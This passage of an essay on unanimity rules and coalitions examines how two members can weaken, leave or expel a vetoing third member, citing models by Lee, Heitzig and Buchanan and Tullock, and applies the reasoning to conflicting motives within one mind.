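Lee and colleagues also prove that a member can gain from joining a group while one of the member's own parts loses. If A were itself a partnership, it might vote for expansion even though one of its partners would be worse off. Every member of the larger group would have formally consented, but the objecting partner would have no vote in that group. A veto therefore protects an objector only if it applies in the group the objector directly belongs to.

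A and B could also weaken C without removing it. If they cut C's weight from a third to a tenth and shared the rest equally, the probability of growth would rise from 48% to about 82%. They would need a rule that allowed this. The post on side payments describes a design by the researcher Andrew Critch in which an AI acts for several people and gives more weight to those who predict its observations better. Under that design, C could lose much of its weight by forecasting poorly, even if its objection had merit.

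### Leaving the group or expelling the objector

A and B can also get past C by leaving. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models players who form and end binding agreements, such as countries that link their carbon markets. Everyone an agreement covers must sign it. In one version of the model any member can end it, and in another all members must agree to end it. Outsiders can't end it in either version, so C couldn't undo an agreement that A and B had signed without it.

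Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once the players reach it, and that three players will reach one. But the model assumes that the full group can always produce a surplus and use side payments of any size to share it so that everybody gains. This assumption fails if A and B have nothing that C wants. Heitzig notes that without such payments, a full agreement would still last, but there would be much less reason to expect one to form.

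Whether C minds a split depends on whose holdings it dislikes. If it cares only about its own group's holdings, its utility rises from −3 to −1 because it is left alone with its 2 units, and A and B get the growth they wanted. If C minds anyone holding units, its utility falls to −6 when A and B get 6 more on their own. Consenting without compensation would have left it no worse off.

A and B's threat to leave therefore limits what C can demand. If they could get 5 new units without C and 6 with its help, they would spend at most 1 unit on trees to keep C in the group. If C minds everyone's holdings, it should accept this, since it would end up with −4.5 instead of −5.5, although its veto used to guarantee it −3. Buchanan and Tullock argue more generally that people who can move between towns need not put up with losses greater than the cost of moving, or spend more than that on persuading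 stubborn neighbours.

Expelling C requires more than leaving does, because A and B would keep the group's name, its contracts and perhaps C's contribution. Under a full unanimity rule, C could veto its own expulsion. If the founding agreement lets two members expel a third, C keeps its veto only as long as A and B tolerate it, and may have to use it only against the expansions it objects to most. A and B might still prefer to keep C if it holds something they can't replace, such as one of the keys to a vault.

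When the members are motives within one mind, A and B can't leave. Expelling C would mean changing what the agent wants, as when someone tries to train himself out of his scruples about money. But if every motive had to agree to his decisions, his scruples would also block the training. He could go ahead only if his other motives could sometimes outvote his scruples, or if someone else did the training.
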